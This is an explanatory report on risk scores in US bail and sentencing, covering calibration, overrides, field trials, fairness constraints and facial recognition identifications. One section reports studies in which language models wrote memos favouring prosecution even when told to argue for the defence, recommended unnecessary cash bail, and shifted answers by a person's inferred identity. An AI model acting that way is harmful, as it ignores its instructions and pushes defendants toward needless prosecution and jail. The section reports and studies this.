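New models can fail such tests too. *Detecting Statistically Significant Fairness Violations in Recidivism Forecasting Algorithms* (2025) compared the predictions of four kinds of model for Black and white people. Logistic regression, linear discriminant analysis and random forests failed the calibration test, while gradient boosting passed. Statistical significance does not show whether the failures were large enough to affect many people.

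### The missing evidence on income

Researchers have made few comparable tests for poor defendants. ProPublica's and Hamilton's error tables cover race but not income. The Indiana study compared defendants by age, sex and race. It also recorded whether each defendant had a job, but used this as an item in the score rather than to compare the score's accuracy for richer and poorer people.

One exception is Duhart Clarke's 2020 master's thesis, *Predictive Validity of the Public Safety Assessment for Indigent Defendants*. She defined indigent defendants as those unable to afford their own lawyer, who make up more than 65% of US defendants, and wrote that no earlier study had tested how well pretrial tools predict outcomes for this group. Her sample was 522 people arrested in May 2018 in a large metropolitan area in the south-eastern United States. She matched indigent defendants with similar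 defendants who were not indigent and found no predictive bias in any of the PSA's scores.

The result is encouraging for the PSA, but a sample this small could easily miss a moderate bias. It is also weak evidence about other tools. The PSA has no items on income, work or housing, and her test did not cover the tools that have them, which are the most likely to treat poor defendants differently.

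## How judges and officers use risk scores

A score without predictive bias can still lead to unequal treatment, because a judge or officer decides what to do with it. Officials may depart from a tool's recommendation (called an override) more often for some defendants than for others, and their habits may change as they get used to a new tool.

Suppose a tool recommends release for 80 of every 100 poor defendants and 80 of every 100 richer ones, and two courts adopt it.

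| Released, of every 100 | Poor | Richer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool's recommendation | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| Both courts before the tool | 50 | 60 | 10 |
| Court A with the tool | 52 | 75 | 23 |
| Court B with the tool | 70 | 75 | 5 |

Judges in court A accept the tool's advice mainly for richer defendants, which more than doubles the gap between richer and poorer defendants. The gap halves in court B, where judges accept the advice for nearly everyone. Testing the tool's accuracy could not reveal this difference between the courts.

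### A poor and an affluent defendant with the same score

The sentencing experiment mentioned earlier, with a poor and an affluent defendant, produced an effect like court A's. For *Impact of risk assessment on judges' fairness in sentencing relatively poor defendants* (2020), Jennifer Skeem, Nicholas Scurich and John Monahan randomly gave each of 340 judges with sentencing experience one of four versions of a case and asked for a sentence of probation, jail or prison. The defendant had committed a drug offence that allowed either probation or incarceration. He was either a casual construction labourer who had dropped out of high school or a computer technician with a degree. Two versions included risk assessment information, which was the same for both men.

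The table shows the probability of incarceration reported in Palo Alto University's summary of the experiment, *The role of risk assessment instruments and algorithms in criminal justice*.

| | Without risk information | With risk information | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor defendant | 45.8% | 61.2% | +15.4 points |
| Affluent defendant | 59.5% | 44.4% | −15.1 points |

Judges were more lenient towards the poor man when they did not have the risk information, but more lenient towards the affluent man when they did. The reversal remained after the researchers adjusted for the judges' sex, race, politics and jurisdiction.

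The researchers explain this by arguing that poverty affects a sentence in two opposite ways. A judge deciding how much a defendant is to blame may see a hard life as a partial excuse, whereas the technician had little excuse. When considering whether the defendant will reoffend, the judge may instead see that hard life as a warning. In a survey the researchers cite, eight in ten judges thought both blame and the risk of reoffending belonged in sentencing. Risk information may lead judges to give more weight to the risk of reoffending. It may also trigger stereotypes that make the same score seem more alarming when the defendant is poor.

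About 85 judges read each version, so each change has a margin of error of roughly 15 points, but chance is unlikely to explain a combined change of 30 points. The effect's size in real courts is much less certain. The researchers chose a borderline case, with a moderate-to-high risk score and an offence that people may associate with poverty. They expect a weaker effect where judges meet the defendant and read a full file.

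The experiment also shows how researchers can miss such an effect. Averaged over the two men, the probability of incarceration was 52.7% without the risk information and 52.8% with it, so a researcher who had not recorded wealth would have concluded that the information made no difference.

### How field studies isolate a score's effect

To measure a score's effect in real courts, researchers need to know what judges would have done without it. The five main field studies differ in how well they establish this.

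| Setting | What the researchers compared | Can it show that the tool caused a change? |
|---|---|---|
| Dane County, Wisconsin | Hearings with and without a score, chosen at random | Yes |
| Virginia | Offenders just above and just below a cut-off | Yes, for people near the cut-off |
| Virginia | Offences covered and not covered by the tool, before and after adoption | Yes, if both would otherwise have followed the same trend |
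| Travis County, Texas | Cases just before and just after an overnight change | Yes, if nothing else changed at that moment |
| New York City | The tool's advice and the judge's decision in each case | No |
| Federal courts | Monthly trends before and after officers adopted the tool | No, because there was no comparison group |

### The randomised trial in Dane County

From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, Dane County ran the first randomised trial of a risk score in real bail hearings. In a randomly chosen half of first hearings, the judicial officer and the lawyers for both sides received the defendant's PSA scores and a recommendation from the county's own grid. In the other half, they received neither. The officer could order cash bail or a signature bond, which lets a defendant leave without paying.

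*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) found that decisions moved modestly towards the recommendations. The table covers defendants with a new-arrest score of 5, which was also the score of the man accused of the car theft.

| Decision | With the PSA | Without the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 45% | 58% |
| Cash bail of up to $500 | 30% | 19% |
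| Higher cash bail | 25% | 23% |

Seeing the score led officers to demand money from 13 more of every 100 such defendants. The amounts were mostly small but could still keep a man with no savings in jail. Across all cases, however, the PSA had no significant effect on days spent in jail before the case ended, missed hearings, new violent offences or the measures of racial fairness. Of defendants whose hearings included the PSA, 28% were involved in new criminal activity, compared with 27% of the others.

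Danser and colleagues suggest two reasons. The PSA did not separate high-risk from low-risk people well in Dane County, where defendants with quite different scores missed court at similar rates. Bail also seemed to change few people's behaviour. The researchers estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave on a signature bond but not on low cash bail. If so, changing who had to pay bail could have prevented little crime, even with a much better score.

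Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, asked whether the PSA helped the judge identify who would be arrested again. Nobody can observe what a defendant given cash bail would have done on a signature bond, but random assignment still allows researchers to estimate whether the PSA prevented unnecessary bail orders. Suppose each half of the trial has 1,000 defendants, of whom 750 would avoid arrest on a signature bond. Researchers cannot observe the 750, but they know that random assignment should make the number about the same in both halves. If 500 people without the PSA and 520 people with it receive signature bonds and avoid arrest, the PSA has prevented 20 unnecessary bail orders. The result would be the same if the unknown number were 700.

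In symbols, let FP be the share of all defendants who get cash bail but would have avoided arrest without it, and TN the share who get a signature bond and do avoid arrest. FP + TN is the same in both halves, so

FP(with PSA) − FP(without PSA) = TN(without PSA) − TN(with PSA)

Everything on the right-hand side is observable.

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied this method to interim data on 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the trial's cases. The judge departed from the recommendation in roughly 30% of cases and agreed with it about 6 percentage points more often when shown it. The PSA did not significantly change the share of wrong decisions overall or among white or non-white defendants.

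The overrides mostly favoured defendants, because the recommendations tended to be harsher than the judge's decisions. Following every recommendation would have led to more unnecessary cash bail, including for non-white defendants. The judge's unaided decisions were clearly better than the PSA alone if one unnecessary bail order is considered at least 1.78 times as bad as one release that ends in an arrest. At lower values the comparison was inconclusive, and the PSA alone was never clearly better. Part of the harshness may come from the county's grid rather than from the scores.

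### Effects that faded in Texas and Virginia

Travis County, which includes Austin, introduced its risk assessment policy overnight. Sloan, Naufal and Caspers (2025), in *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*, compared cases from before and after the change. Releases on a bond that required no money rose by 6.5%, and pretrial detention fell by 8.5%. Such bonds matter most to people who cannot pay. Violent crime by released defendants did not increase, but there were some signs that nonviolent crime did.

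Neither gain lasted beyond two months, so a county that measured only the first few weeks would have judged the policy a success. Judges may have returned to their old habits, but this kind of comparison also becomes less reliable over time, as other things change.

Judges in Virginia also seemed to rely on scores less over time. In the early 2000s, the state added two instruments to its sentencing guidelines. One identified low-risk people convicted of nonviolent felonies, whom judges could divert from jail or prison. The other allowed longer sentences for high-risk sex offenders. Judges were free to ignore both.

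Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared people whose scores fell just on either side of a cut-off. People one point apart differ little in actual risk, so a sudden jump in sentences at the cut-off must come mainly from the tool's recommendation. Nonviolent offenders who narrowly qualified for diversion were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those who narrowly missed it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Sex offenders just above their cut-off were 6 percentage points more likely to be incarcerated than those just below it, and their sentences were 34% longer. Judges still diverted fewer than half of the nonviolent offenders whom the tool recommended for diversion.

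The nonviolent instrument mainly changed who went to prison. Stevenson and Doleac compared the change in sentencing after its adoption with the trend for offences it did not cover. They found no overall change in incarceration or sentence length, and no robust evidence that reoffending fell.

One reason is that judges were lenient towards young people, who had high scores. Like poverty in the experiment, youth can make a defendant seem both less blameworthy and more likely to offend again. Virginia's judges still became harsher with offenders under 23, whose probability of incarceration rose by 4 percentage points relative to older offenders. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that it would have risen by 15 points if judges had followed every recommendation, so in this case overrides protected young defendants.

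Overrides did not protect Black defendants in the same way. Stevenson and Doleac found no change in racial disparities across the state, although their estimates could not rule out a moderate increase in Black defendants' relative sentence lengths. In the courts where the scores appeared to influence judges most, sentences for Black defendants rose relative to those for white defendants. Black defendants had higher scores on average, and judges were also more likely to be lenient with a high-scoring white defendant than with a Black defendant with the same score. Yi-Jen Ho also found that judges seemed to misapply the software's advice by race, although the advice helped reduce their greater leniency toward women (Tulane University, *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders*, 2024).

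The state intended the instrument to lengthen sentences for sex offenders and authorised its use only for that purpose, but their average sentences fell. One possible explanation is that judges risk public blame if someone they release commits a serious crime, and they can cite a low score in their defence. This may also explain why a tool can make some judges more lenient without giving them much new information.

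### Overrides in New York City

New York City's Release Assessment predicts whether a defendant will return to court. Staff interview people before their first hearing and score them from 0 to 25, with higher scores for those considered more likely to return. The judge then receives one of three recommendations: release the person without conditions, consider all options, or do not release the person without conditions.

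*Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment* (Goh, Rempel and Weill, 2025) covers 251,917 cases from 2021 to 2023. The assessment recommended unconditional release for 88% of defendants, but judges ordered it for 63%. In felony cases, judges followed advice against release far more often than advice in favour of it.

| Charge | Followed advice to release | Followed advice not to release |
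|---|---|---|
| Violent felony | 30% | 96% |
| Nonviolent felony | 51% | 89% |
| Misdemeanour | 83% | 75% |

The tool treated racial groups almost identically in violent felony cases, but judges did not.

| Violent felony cases | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool recommended release | 78% | 78% | 77% |
| Judge followed that advice | 26% | 32% | 43% |
| Judge set bail despite that advice | 44% | 39% | 29% |

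The tool recommended release for 78 of every 100 Black defendants facing a violent felony charge, and judges released about 20 of them. It recommended release for 77 of every 100 white defendants facing such a charge, and judges released about 33 of them.

After Goh and colleagues adjusted for factors such as criminal history, charge, borough and housing, the racial gap in following release advice shrank from 17 percentage points to 9. They do not treat the remaining gap as proof of overt racial bias. Their data grouped charges broadly, putting robbery in the same category as homicide, so some of the gap could reflect differences between cases.

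Goh and colleagues found that judges were almost half as likely to follow advice to release people with no current address as advice to release people who had spent at least three years at their last two addresses. The tool's advice already took their living situation into account, so a judge who then holds the lack of an address against a poor defendant counts the same disadvantage twice. Judges also seemed to double-count past convictions and warrants.

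New York law allows judges to set bail to make sure a defendant returns to court, not because he seems dangerous. People facing violent felony charges are, if anything, more likely to return than others. But judges followed advice to release defendants in only 11% of violent felony cases involving weapons, compared with 48% of those involving assault, which suggests they were also considering danger. The law is not entirely clear, because amendments in 2022 require judges to consider any history of using or possessing guns and whether the alleged offence caused serious harm.

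Goh and colleagues conclude that judges hold or supervise many people who would have returned to court anyway. Among released defendants with a perfect score of 25, 96% attended every hearing, yet judges released only 39% of people with that score who faced a violent felony charge. However, the 96% covers only people whom judges chose to release, and those they held might have attended less often. The study found a large difference between the tool's advice and judges' decisions, but it cannot show whether judges read the advice or how the tool changed their decisions. Even a judge who never looked at the advice would match it in some cases.

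Judges' decisions also varied by borough. When the tool recommended releasing people charged with nonviolent felonies, judges released 72% of them in the Bronx but only 39% to 43% in Manhattan, Queens and Staten Island. In violent felony cases, judges followed release recommendations 44% of the time in early 2020, before the pandemic. That rate fell to 33% by the end of the year and averaged 30% from 2021 to 2023. The pandemic and changes to bail law make it hard to tell whether judges were losing interest in the tool.

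### Twenty years of federal recommendations

Lowenkamp, Skeem and Montoya (2024), in *Racial Disparity in Federal Pretrial Detention Recommendations*, examined federal pretrial officers' advice to judges in 653,643 cases between October 2004 and March 2024. At the start of that period, officers recommended detention for Black defendants at an estimated 1.68 times the rate for white defendants. By the end, the ratio had fallen to 1.17.

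The timing is some evidence that the federal instrument, the PTRA, contributed. The ratio had been rising slightly until October 2011, when officers first completed the PTRA before more than half of hearings. It then dropped by about 0.08 and continued to fall by about 0.005 a month. It showed no further significant change in July 2014, when completing the form became an official part of officers' workload.

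Lowenkamp and colleagues say that this does not show that the PTRA caused the decline. Officers across the country adopted it at the same time, so there are no similar districts without it to use for comparison. Any other change in federal policing, charging or training during those years could have had the same effect.

The ratio can also fall even when more Black defendants go to jail. If officers recommend detention for 50% of Black defendants and 30% of white defendants, the ratio is 1.67. If those figures rise to 70% and 60%, the ratio falls to 1.17. Federal detention rose over the period, and judges now detain more than two-thirds of defendants. When Lowenkamp and colleagues adjusted for the detention rate and types of charge, they still found a decline in the ratio after 2011, so higher detention does not seem to explain all of it. The study did not compare richer and poorer defendants.

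### Two reviews of the evidence

The federal study's findings on race match most earlier research. Of the 21 articles Lawson and colleagues reviewed, ten found that risk instruments neither created nor worsened disparities, eight found that they reduced them, and three found that they had a disparate impact. Only one of those three was rated strong for quality, but the other studies had similar weaknesses. Few compared decisions before and after a court adopted an instrument, and most covered only the pretrial stage. These results are therefore evidence against a large, general increase in racial disparity, but they cannot rule out an increase in particular courts.

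Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the tools have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions. They cite an earlier review of 22 studies in which the odds of incarceration were 37% lower with a tool than without one. If that estimate is right, using a tool would reduce an incarceration rate of 50% to about 39%. But more than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias, and the one randomised trial found little effect.

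They also see no evidence that judges rely too heavily on scores, since overrides are common and the influence of Virginia's scores faded. This is a good reply to the fear that judges will simply obey a computer, but it does not answer the concern from the experiment with the construction labourer and the technician, in which the score influenced judges in opposite directions depending on the defendant's wealth. Large effects in opposite directions can average out to a small one.

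The quality of overrides also varies between judges. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study of 62 judges by Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang, which found that some made better decisions than the algorithm recommended. Those judges seemed to make good use of facts the algorithm lacked, such as aggravating details of the offence. Judges who did worse than the algorithm were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, although having such an address did little to predict misconduct. Banning overrides would therefore prevent some good decisions as well as bad ones.

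### Advice from language models

A risk score is just a number, but a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, can write a whole argument for charging or jailing someone. Companies already sell prosecutors tools built on these models. One, ProsecutionAI, is advertised as preparing a first draft of charges and cutting a day's work to an hour.

In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Pulvino, Sutton and Naddeo (2026) tested whether a model's advice changes with a suspect's race. They took 20 real police reports on shoplifting, drug possession and possession with intent to distribute, and varied the name and race of the person arrested. They also wrote a version of each report with a clear legal flaw, such as an unconstitutional act by the police. They had GPT-3.5-Turbo write more than 140,000 legal memos from these reports, some as a prosecutor and some as a defence lawyer, and varied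 how much background the instructions gave.

The memos consistently favoured prosecution over dismissal or diversion, even when there was little evidence, a clear constitutional violation or an instruction to write for the defence. They did not differ starkly by race, but a model that is equally harsh to everyone can still have a disparate impact. Suppose police in a city arrest Black residents for shoplifting at three times the rate of white residents. If the memos lead prosecutors to drop fewer weak cases, whatever the defendant's race, there will be about three times as many extra shoplifting prosecutions per Black resident as per white resident.

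Pulvino and colleagues worry that busy lawyers will defer to the memos, but they did not study what prosecutors did with them. The evidence that judges often override risk scores is only partly reassuring, because a finished memo also saves a prosecutor hours of work, which is a reason to keep it.

GPT-3.5-Turbo is several generations old, so the results are weak evidence of how often current models would miss an illegal search. Pulvino and colleagues suggest that newer models may be better at legal reasoning but also more sensitive to subtle signs of race, such as a name. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025) found that models inferred people's identity from their wording and changed their answers accordingly, for example by recommending lower salaries for non-white job applicants. The tests did not involve defendants, but police reports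 and interview transcripts often contain a suspect's own words.

Ben-Michael and colleagues gave Llama 3, another older model, the PSA's inputs for the Dane County defendants and asked whether to impose cash bail. In every racial and sex group they examined, the model recommended unnecessary bail substantially more often than the judge imposed it. *LLMs on Trial* (2025) found that the sentences a small Llama 3.1 model gave changed slightly when the case described the defendant as unemployed instead of as a worker.

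Other researchers see a case for using the models in sentencing. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) reports that every model tested stayed closer to the judges' average sentence than the judges did. Using the models could therefore make a defendant's sentence depend less on which judge hears the case. But if judges on average give Black or poor defendants longer sentences for the same conduct, a model that matches the average will do so too, and more consistently.

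## Changes to the scores and decision rules

A court that finds a gap between groups can change what the model predicts, which facts it uses, how developers fit it, the cut-off score, or what happens to people above the cut-off. It can also stop using scores. Most of these changes reduce the harm that mistakes do to some people and increase it for others.

### Labels and inputs

Developers can make scores depend less on police patrols by changing the outcome the model is trained to predict. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021), in *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers*, suggest using serious offences or convictions. People in heavily patrolled areas stand to gain most. But these outcomes are rarer, so the model has fewer examples to learn from and its forecasts become less reliable for everyone. If police rearrest 300 of 1,000 released people for any offence but only 30 for a violent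 one, a model trained on violent rearrests has a tenth as many examples.

Developers predicting rare outcomes must also decide which mistakes are worse. According to *Improving Fairness in Criminal Justice Algorithmic Risk Assessments* (2021), arrests for violence after a first hearing are so uncommon that a model built to make the fewest mistakes would never predict one. The researchers therefore gave missed violent arrests more weight than false alarms. Their model then predicted a violent arrest for 28% of white offenders, and 5% of those it cleared were later arrested for violence. A different weighting would have flagged more or fewer people with the same records.

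Dropping an input gives the same score to people who differ only on that input, such as the two men with the same record but different jobs and housing. It may reduce accuracy, though the earlier evidence suggests the loss is often small for questions about work and housing. Dropping an input can also be harmful, since a tool that ignores sex overstates women's risk, as in Broward County.

Ludwig and Mullainathan argue that, for similar reasons, a model may need a defendant's race as an input. They imagine a city where half of all arrests of minority residents are false and no arrests of white residents are. Without race, the model has to treat every arrest as equally informative. If race is included, it could give fewer points for a minority resident's arrest, which is weaker evidence of future behaviour. This works only if the outcome it is trained to predict is free of the same error.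 Past false arrests may predict future ones well, so missed hearings would be a safer outcome to use than new arrests.

### Fairness constraints during training

Developers can also require the model to meet a fairness condition while they fit it. Sometimes they can find a model with a smaller racial gap and little or no loss of accuracy, because many different models can be about equally accurate and some have smaller gaps than others. Reducing the gap further usually makes the model less accurate at predicting the label, such as rearrest. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue that this loss of accuracy does not necessarily harm society, because rearrest is a biased measure of crime.

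Their main dataset contains 60,789 COMPAS records from Broward County. They trained models to predict whether COMPAS had given a high score, not whether the person reoffended. They then searched for a version that met statistical parity, giving low scores to equal shares of Black people and everyone else. Its accuracy in matching COMPAS fell by 31% for Black people and 5% for others.

A second test compared the predictions with ProPublica's rearrest records, after correcting the error that Barenstein found. The table is calculated from their published counts.

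| | Black, standard model | Black, parity model | Others, standard model | Others, parity model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 621 | 621 | 623 | 623 |
| Flagged as high risk | 218 | 14 | 82 | 9 |
| Flagged, not rearrested | 63 | 2 | 27 | 1 |
| Rearrested, not flagged | 107 | 250 | 124 | 171 |
| Correct predictions | 73% | 59% | 76% | 72% |

The parity model treats the groups alike by flagging almost nobody. A model that flagged nobody would have been correct for 58% of the Black group. The change prevents false flags for 87 people, 61 of them Black, but leaves unflagged 190 more people whom police rearrested. If courts released everyone without a flag, any crimes those 190 people committed could harm others.

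Cofone and Khern-am-nuai's other constraint, equalised odds, which is meant to make error rates equal, better supports their argument. The number of Black people wrongly flagged fell from 96 to 27, while overall accuracy for the group barely changed, from 74.6% to 74.2%. But the model missed 133 Black people who were rearrested, up from 62. Its error rates also remained unequal, since it wrongly flagged 8% of Black people who were not rearrested and 3% of others.

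The earlier work on label bias showed that a model can become worse at predicting arrest without becoming worse at predicting crime. But Cofone and Khern-am-nuai have no data on undetected offending, so they cannot show that this happened here. Statistical parity would correct the bias in arrests only if the groups posed equal risks, which is disputed. The parity model would have no drawback only if most of the additional rearrests it missed were false or trivial.

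Two of their other findings are weaker than they appear. They estimate that being Black raises a person's COMPAS score by 12% to 19% with criminal history and other characteristics held equal, but their list of variables includes no count of past arrests or convictions, so the estimate cannot separate the effect of race from that of criminal record. They also report that AI amplifies bias, because Black people were 2.07 times as likely as others to have a high COMPAS score and 2.66 times as likely to get one from their imitation of it. Yes-or-no models often exaggerate such differences. If 55% of one group and 45% of another had high scores, a model that used only group membership would flag everyone in the first group and nobody in the second. The higher ratio in their imitation is therefore weak evidence about COMPAS itself.

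### Different thresholds for each group

Setting a separate cut-off for each group, without changing the model, can equalise detention rates or false positive rates exactly. Suppose a county has 300 jail places and two groups of 500 defendants.

| Risk of reoffending | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 200 | 100 |
| 40% | 100 | 100 |
| 20% | 200 | 300 |

Under a single threshold, the county jails everyone with a 60% risk, which is 40% of group A and 20% of group B. To detain 30% of each group, it must release 50 people from group A with a 60% risk and jail 50 people from group B with a 40% risk. It should then expect 30 more offences by group A and 20 fewer by group B. The 50 people from group B lose their liberty, and Mayson warns that many of the additional victims would probably belong to group A, which the change was meant to help.

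*Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) did this calculation with the Broward County data, also assuming that the court detained 30% of defendants. Under each fairness rule it tested, even with the best available thresholds, the court would jail some lower-risk defendants, and there would be more violent crime than under a rule aimed only at public safety. These estimates also rely on arrest data, so Cofone and Khern-am-nuai's objection applies to them.

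*Beyond the Algorithm*, by Picard, Watkins and colleagues, rejects separate models or thresholds for each race as worse than the problem they are meant to solve. A court would have to decide each defendant's race before scoring him, and the practice would probably face a constitutional challenge.

### Changing what a score triggers

Picard and colleagues, at the Center for Court Innovation in New York, tested a different remedy. They built a nine-factor research tool and applied it to more than 175,000 Black, Hispanic and white people arrested in the city in 2015. The tool was about equally accurate for each group, with AUCs from 0.72 to 0.74. They compared actual detention rates with the rates that simple rules would have produced.

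| Who stays in jail | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual decisions in 2015 | 31% | 25% | 22% |
| Top two of five risk bands | 37% | 29% | 18% |
| Top risk band only | 22% | 16% | 10% |
| Serious charge, whatever the risk | 21% | 19% | 15% |
| Serious charge and top two risk bands | 13% | 14% | 13% |

Detaining only people in the top risk band would have jailed fewer people of every race than judges did, but Black defendants would have been detained at 2.2 times the white rate, up from 1.4 times. Detaining only those in the top band who were also charged with a violent felony or a domestic violence offence would reportedly have cut detention by 51% and nearly removed the gap.

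The man accused of the car theft would get about 25 points on this tool, 14 of them for being young and male. The top band starts at 20, so any of the rules based on risk alone would keep him in jail. He would be released under the charge limit, because car theft is not a violent crime.

The simulation assumes that judges always follow each rule and that everyone the rule selects stays in jail. It measures rearrest over two years, although only 36% of those rearrested were rearrested before their case ended, and it does not adjust for time spent in jail. It also does not estimate how much crime would increase. In the top band, 72% of people were rearrested within two years, and the charge limit would release the people in that band with less serious charges. Much of the added harm would fall on victims of theft and other nonviolent crime.

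The published figures are also inconsistent. Adding a charge limit to a rule based on risk can only reduce the number of people detained. Detaining everyone in the top two risk bands would have jailed 10% of the white defendants who were not rearrested, but the paper gives 14% for the rule that combines risk and charge. Nonprofit Quarterly (2019) describes the combined rule as also covering moderate risk, so the simulation may have used a lower cut-off than the paper states.

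The equal detention rates are harder to explain. If 15% of white defendants had serious charges and the combined rule held 13% of white defendants, about 87% of those with serious charges must have been above the risk cut-off. The same calculation gives 62% for Black defendants, even though they had higher scores overall. If charge and risk were unrelated, the rule as stated would hold about 8% of Black defendants and 3% of white ones. The fall in detention is better supported than the equal rates. Only 19% of all defendants had a serious charge, so the combined rule could not have held more than that, while judges held 26%.

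### The Kleinberg simulation and what happened in court

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), by Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and two colleagues, described an earlier New York simulation that raised hopes that a better algorithm could reduce both jailing and racial disparity. The researchers had to address the fact that nobody knows whether a jailed defendant would have missed court.

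The researchers solved this problem by comparing lenient judges with strict ones. The most lenient fifth of judges had a release rate nearly 25 percentage points higher than the strictest fifth, although their cases were similar. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict one releases 65. The algorithm picks the 25 riskiest of the lenient judge's 90, and the researchers treat them as jailed. They then compare missed hearings among the remaining 65 with those among the strict judge's 65, all of whom were actually released.

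The algorithm was better than the strict judges at selecting which defendants to jail. In the wider simulation, it could have cut jailing by up to 42% without increasing missed hearings, and reduced the share of jailed people who were Black or Hispanic.

Ludwig and Mullainathan later explained why such gains may not appear in a real courtroom. The simulations assume that judges always follow the tool, but real judges can override it. Judges may also care about things that the algorithm does not predict, or know facts that it lacks. Those facts sometimes improve a decision, but judges can also draw the wrong conclusions from them.

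The release tool that New York adopted in 2019, which the two economists helped to build, is a partial test.

| | Black | White | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old tool recommended release | 31.7% | 41.1% | 9.4 points |
| New tool recommended release | 83.9% | 83.5% | 0.4 points |
| Judges released, with the new tool | 69.4% | 72.0% | 2.6 points |

The new tool removed almost the whole gap in recommendations, but judges' decisions restored some of it. The city had changed the threshold as well as the model, and under the new threshold the tool recommended release for far more people. A rule that recommends release for five-sixths of defendants leaves less room for a gap.

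### Measures that need no score

Text message reminders may do more than forecasts to get people to court. *Automated Court Date Reminders Reduce Warrants for Arrest* (Chohlas-Wood et al., 2023) reports a randomised trial with 5,709 clients of the public defender in Santa Clara County, California, all of whom could not afford a lawyer. Courts issued warrants for missed hearings for 12.1% of clients who did not get automated reminders and 9.7% of those who did. The share jailed for missed hearings fell from 6.6% to 5.2%. This improvement did not require detaining anyone, but reminders do not address new crime.

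Evidence that help with transport reduces missed hearings is weaker. Rebecca Brough and colleagues ran a small randomised pilot in the Seattle area that subsidised public transport for public defender clients, and found no clear effect on missed hearings. A lift to court may still help someone who lives far from a bus route.

Releasing people by default has a better record. In 2018, Philadelphia's chief prosecutor stopped asking for cash bail for many less serious charges. Aurélie Ouss and Megan Stevenson, in *Does Cash Bail Deter Misconduct?* (2023), found that more defendants were released without having to pay and that neither missed hearings nor new crime clearly increased. But the number in jail did not fall, apparently because the reform mostly saved money for defendants who could have paid bail and did not reach those who were too poor to pay.

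A limit on time in jail can be applied without a forecast. *New York City jails* simulated such a limit by taking jail records from 2014 to 2020 and shortening every stay longer than a chosen number of days. The city had already released many of its longest-held prisoners early in the pandemic. Because the simulation covers only jail numbers, it cannot show how many people would return to court.

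### Abolition, cash bail and unaided judgment

Abolitionists want courts to stop using risk scores altogether. They argue that no adjustment can remove bias from records produced by unequal policing, and that a score makes it look scientific to jail someone for what similar people did. Bernard Harcourt predicted that risk tools would "unquestionably aggravate the already intolerable racial imbalance" in prisons. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai add that software repeats a bias at a scale no single judge could, and that their results could support a ban. The Pretrial Justice Institute, a US reform group, still encouraged courts to use the tools in 2019 but withdrew its support in 2020.

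Most of the field studies described earlier found no increase in racial disparity, so they do not support Harcourt's prediction as a general rule. The abolitionists' moral objection does not depend on that evidence, because it holds that jailing a legally innocent person on a forecast is wrong even if the forecast is accurate. The objection applies equally to a judge's own prediction, so removing the software would not resolve it unless courts also detained fewer people.

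Defenders of the tools say that judges do worse on their own. Ludwig and Mullainathan cite research suggesting that discrimination accounts for about two-thirds of the gap in release rates between Black and white defendants. Other studies they cite found that Louisiana judges gave sentences about 6% longer after the state university's football team lost unexpectedly. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. An outsider can also test a program on thousands of cases and correct it, which is much harder to do with a judge.

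This evidence is strong on inconsistency but weaker on accuracy. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* describes an experiment in which 400 people recruited online read short descriptions of defendants and predicted who would reoffend. They were right 62% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS. In Dane County, the judge's own bail decisions were at least as good as the PSA's recommendations.

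For poor defendants, the more important comparison is with cash bail, which sorts defendants by wealth. A score that left out questions about income and housing would at least tend to rank them by risk. But a score helps a poor defendant only if the court stops asking him for money. In Dane County, where cash bail remained available, officers who saw a new-arrest score of 5 demanded money more often.

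In 2017, New Jersey adopted the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a risk score, statewide and nearly ended cash bail, making release the default for most charges. According to the state judiciary, its jails held about 3,000 fewer Black people in 2018 than in 2012, although Black people still made up 54% of the jail population. Some of the decline came before the reform, and because the score and the new bail rules took effect together, it is unclear from these figures how much the PSA contributed.

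## Facial recognition and wrongful arrests

Bail reform does not prevent wrongful arrests, because courts set bail only after an arrest. The man accused of the car theft became a suspect when police ran a petrol station's picture of the driver through facial recognition software. If he was not the driver, his bail hearing, risk score and plea offer all resulted from a mistaken identification.

### From a camera still to an arrest warrant

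A facial recognition search starts with a probe image, a picture of the unknown suspect. Software turns the face into a list of numbers, compares it with every photograph in a database and gives each photograph a similarity score. It then shows the detective a candidate list. Some systems list every photograph above a threshold score, and others list a fixed number of the most similar faces. A fixed-length list contains candidates even when the suspect's photograph is not in the database, in which case everyone on the list is innocent.

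Facial recognition scores are easy to misread. NIST, the US standards agency that tests these algorithms, warns that a similarity score is not the probability of a match. Such a misreading harmed Robert Dillon, a Florida man. Police were looking for a man who had tried to lure a child at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach. ABC News' *Man sues law enforcement* (2026) reports that the software rated Dillon "a 93% match" to a poor-quality surveillance image. That does not mean there was a 93% chance that he was the man. If 20 people in the database had scored 93%, at least 19 would have been innocent.

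The detective next chooses a candidate, often by comparing the photographs by eye, and may show a witness a line-up of the candidate's photograph and several "fillers", photographs of people the police know to be innocent. A witness's choice normally adds new evidence, but here the software selected the candidate because he looks like the offender, so a witness who picks the closest likeness will tend to pick him whether or not he is guilty. Suppose the software finds the best likeness to the car thief among a million photographs, and the detective adds five fillers of about the same age and build. The petrol station clerk then sees six faces, only one of them chosen for its close resemblance to the thief. In a brief supporting Porcha Woodruff, whom Detroit police wrongly arrested, the ACLU (2024), a civil liberties group, argued that such an identification is inherently suggestive.

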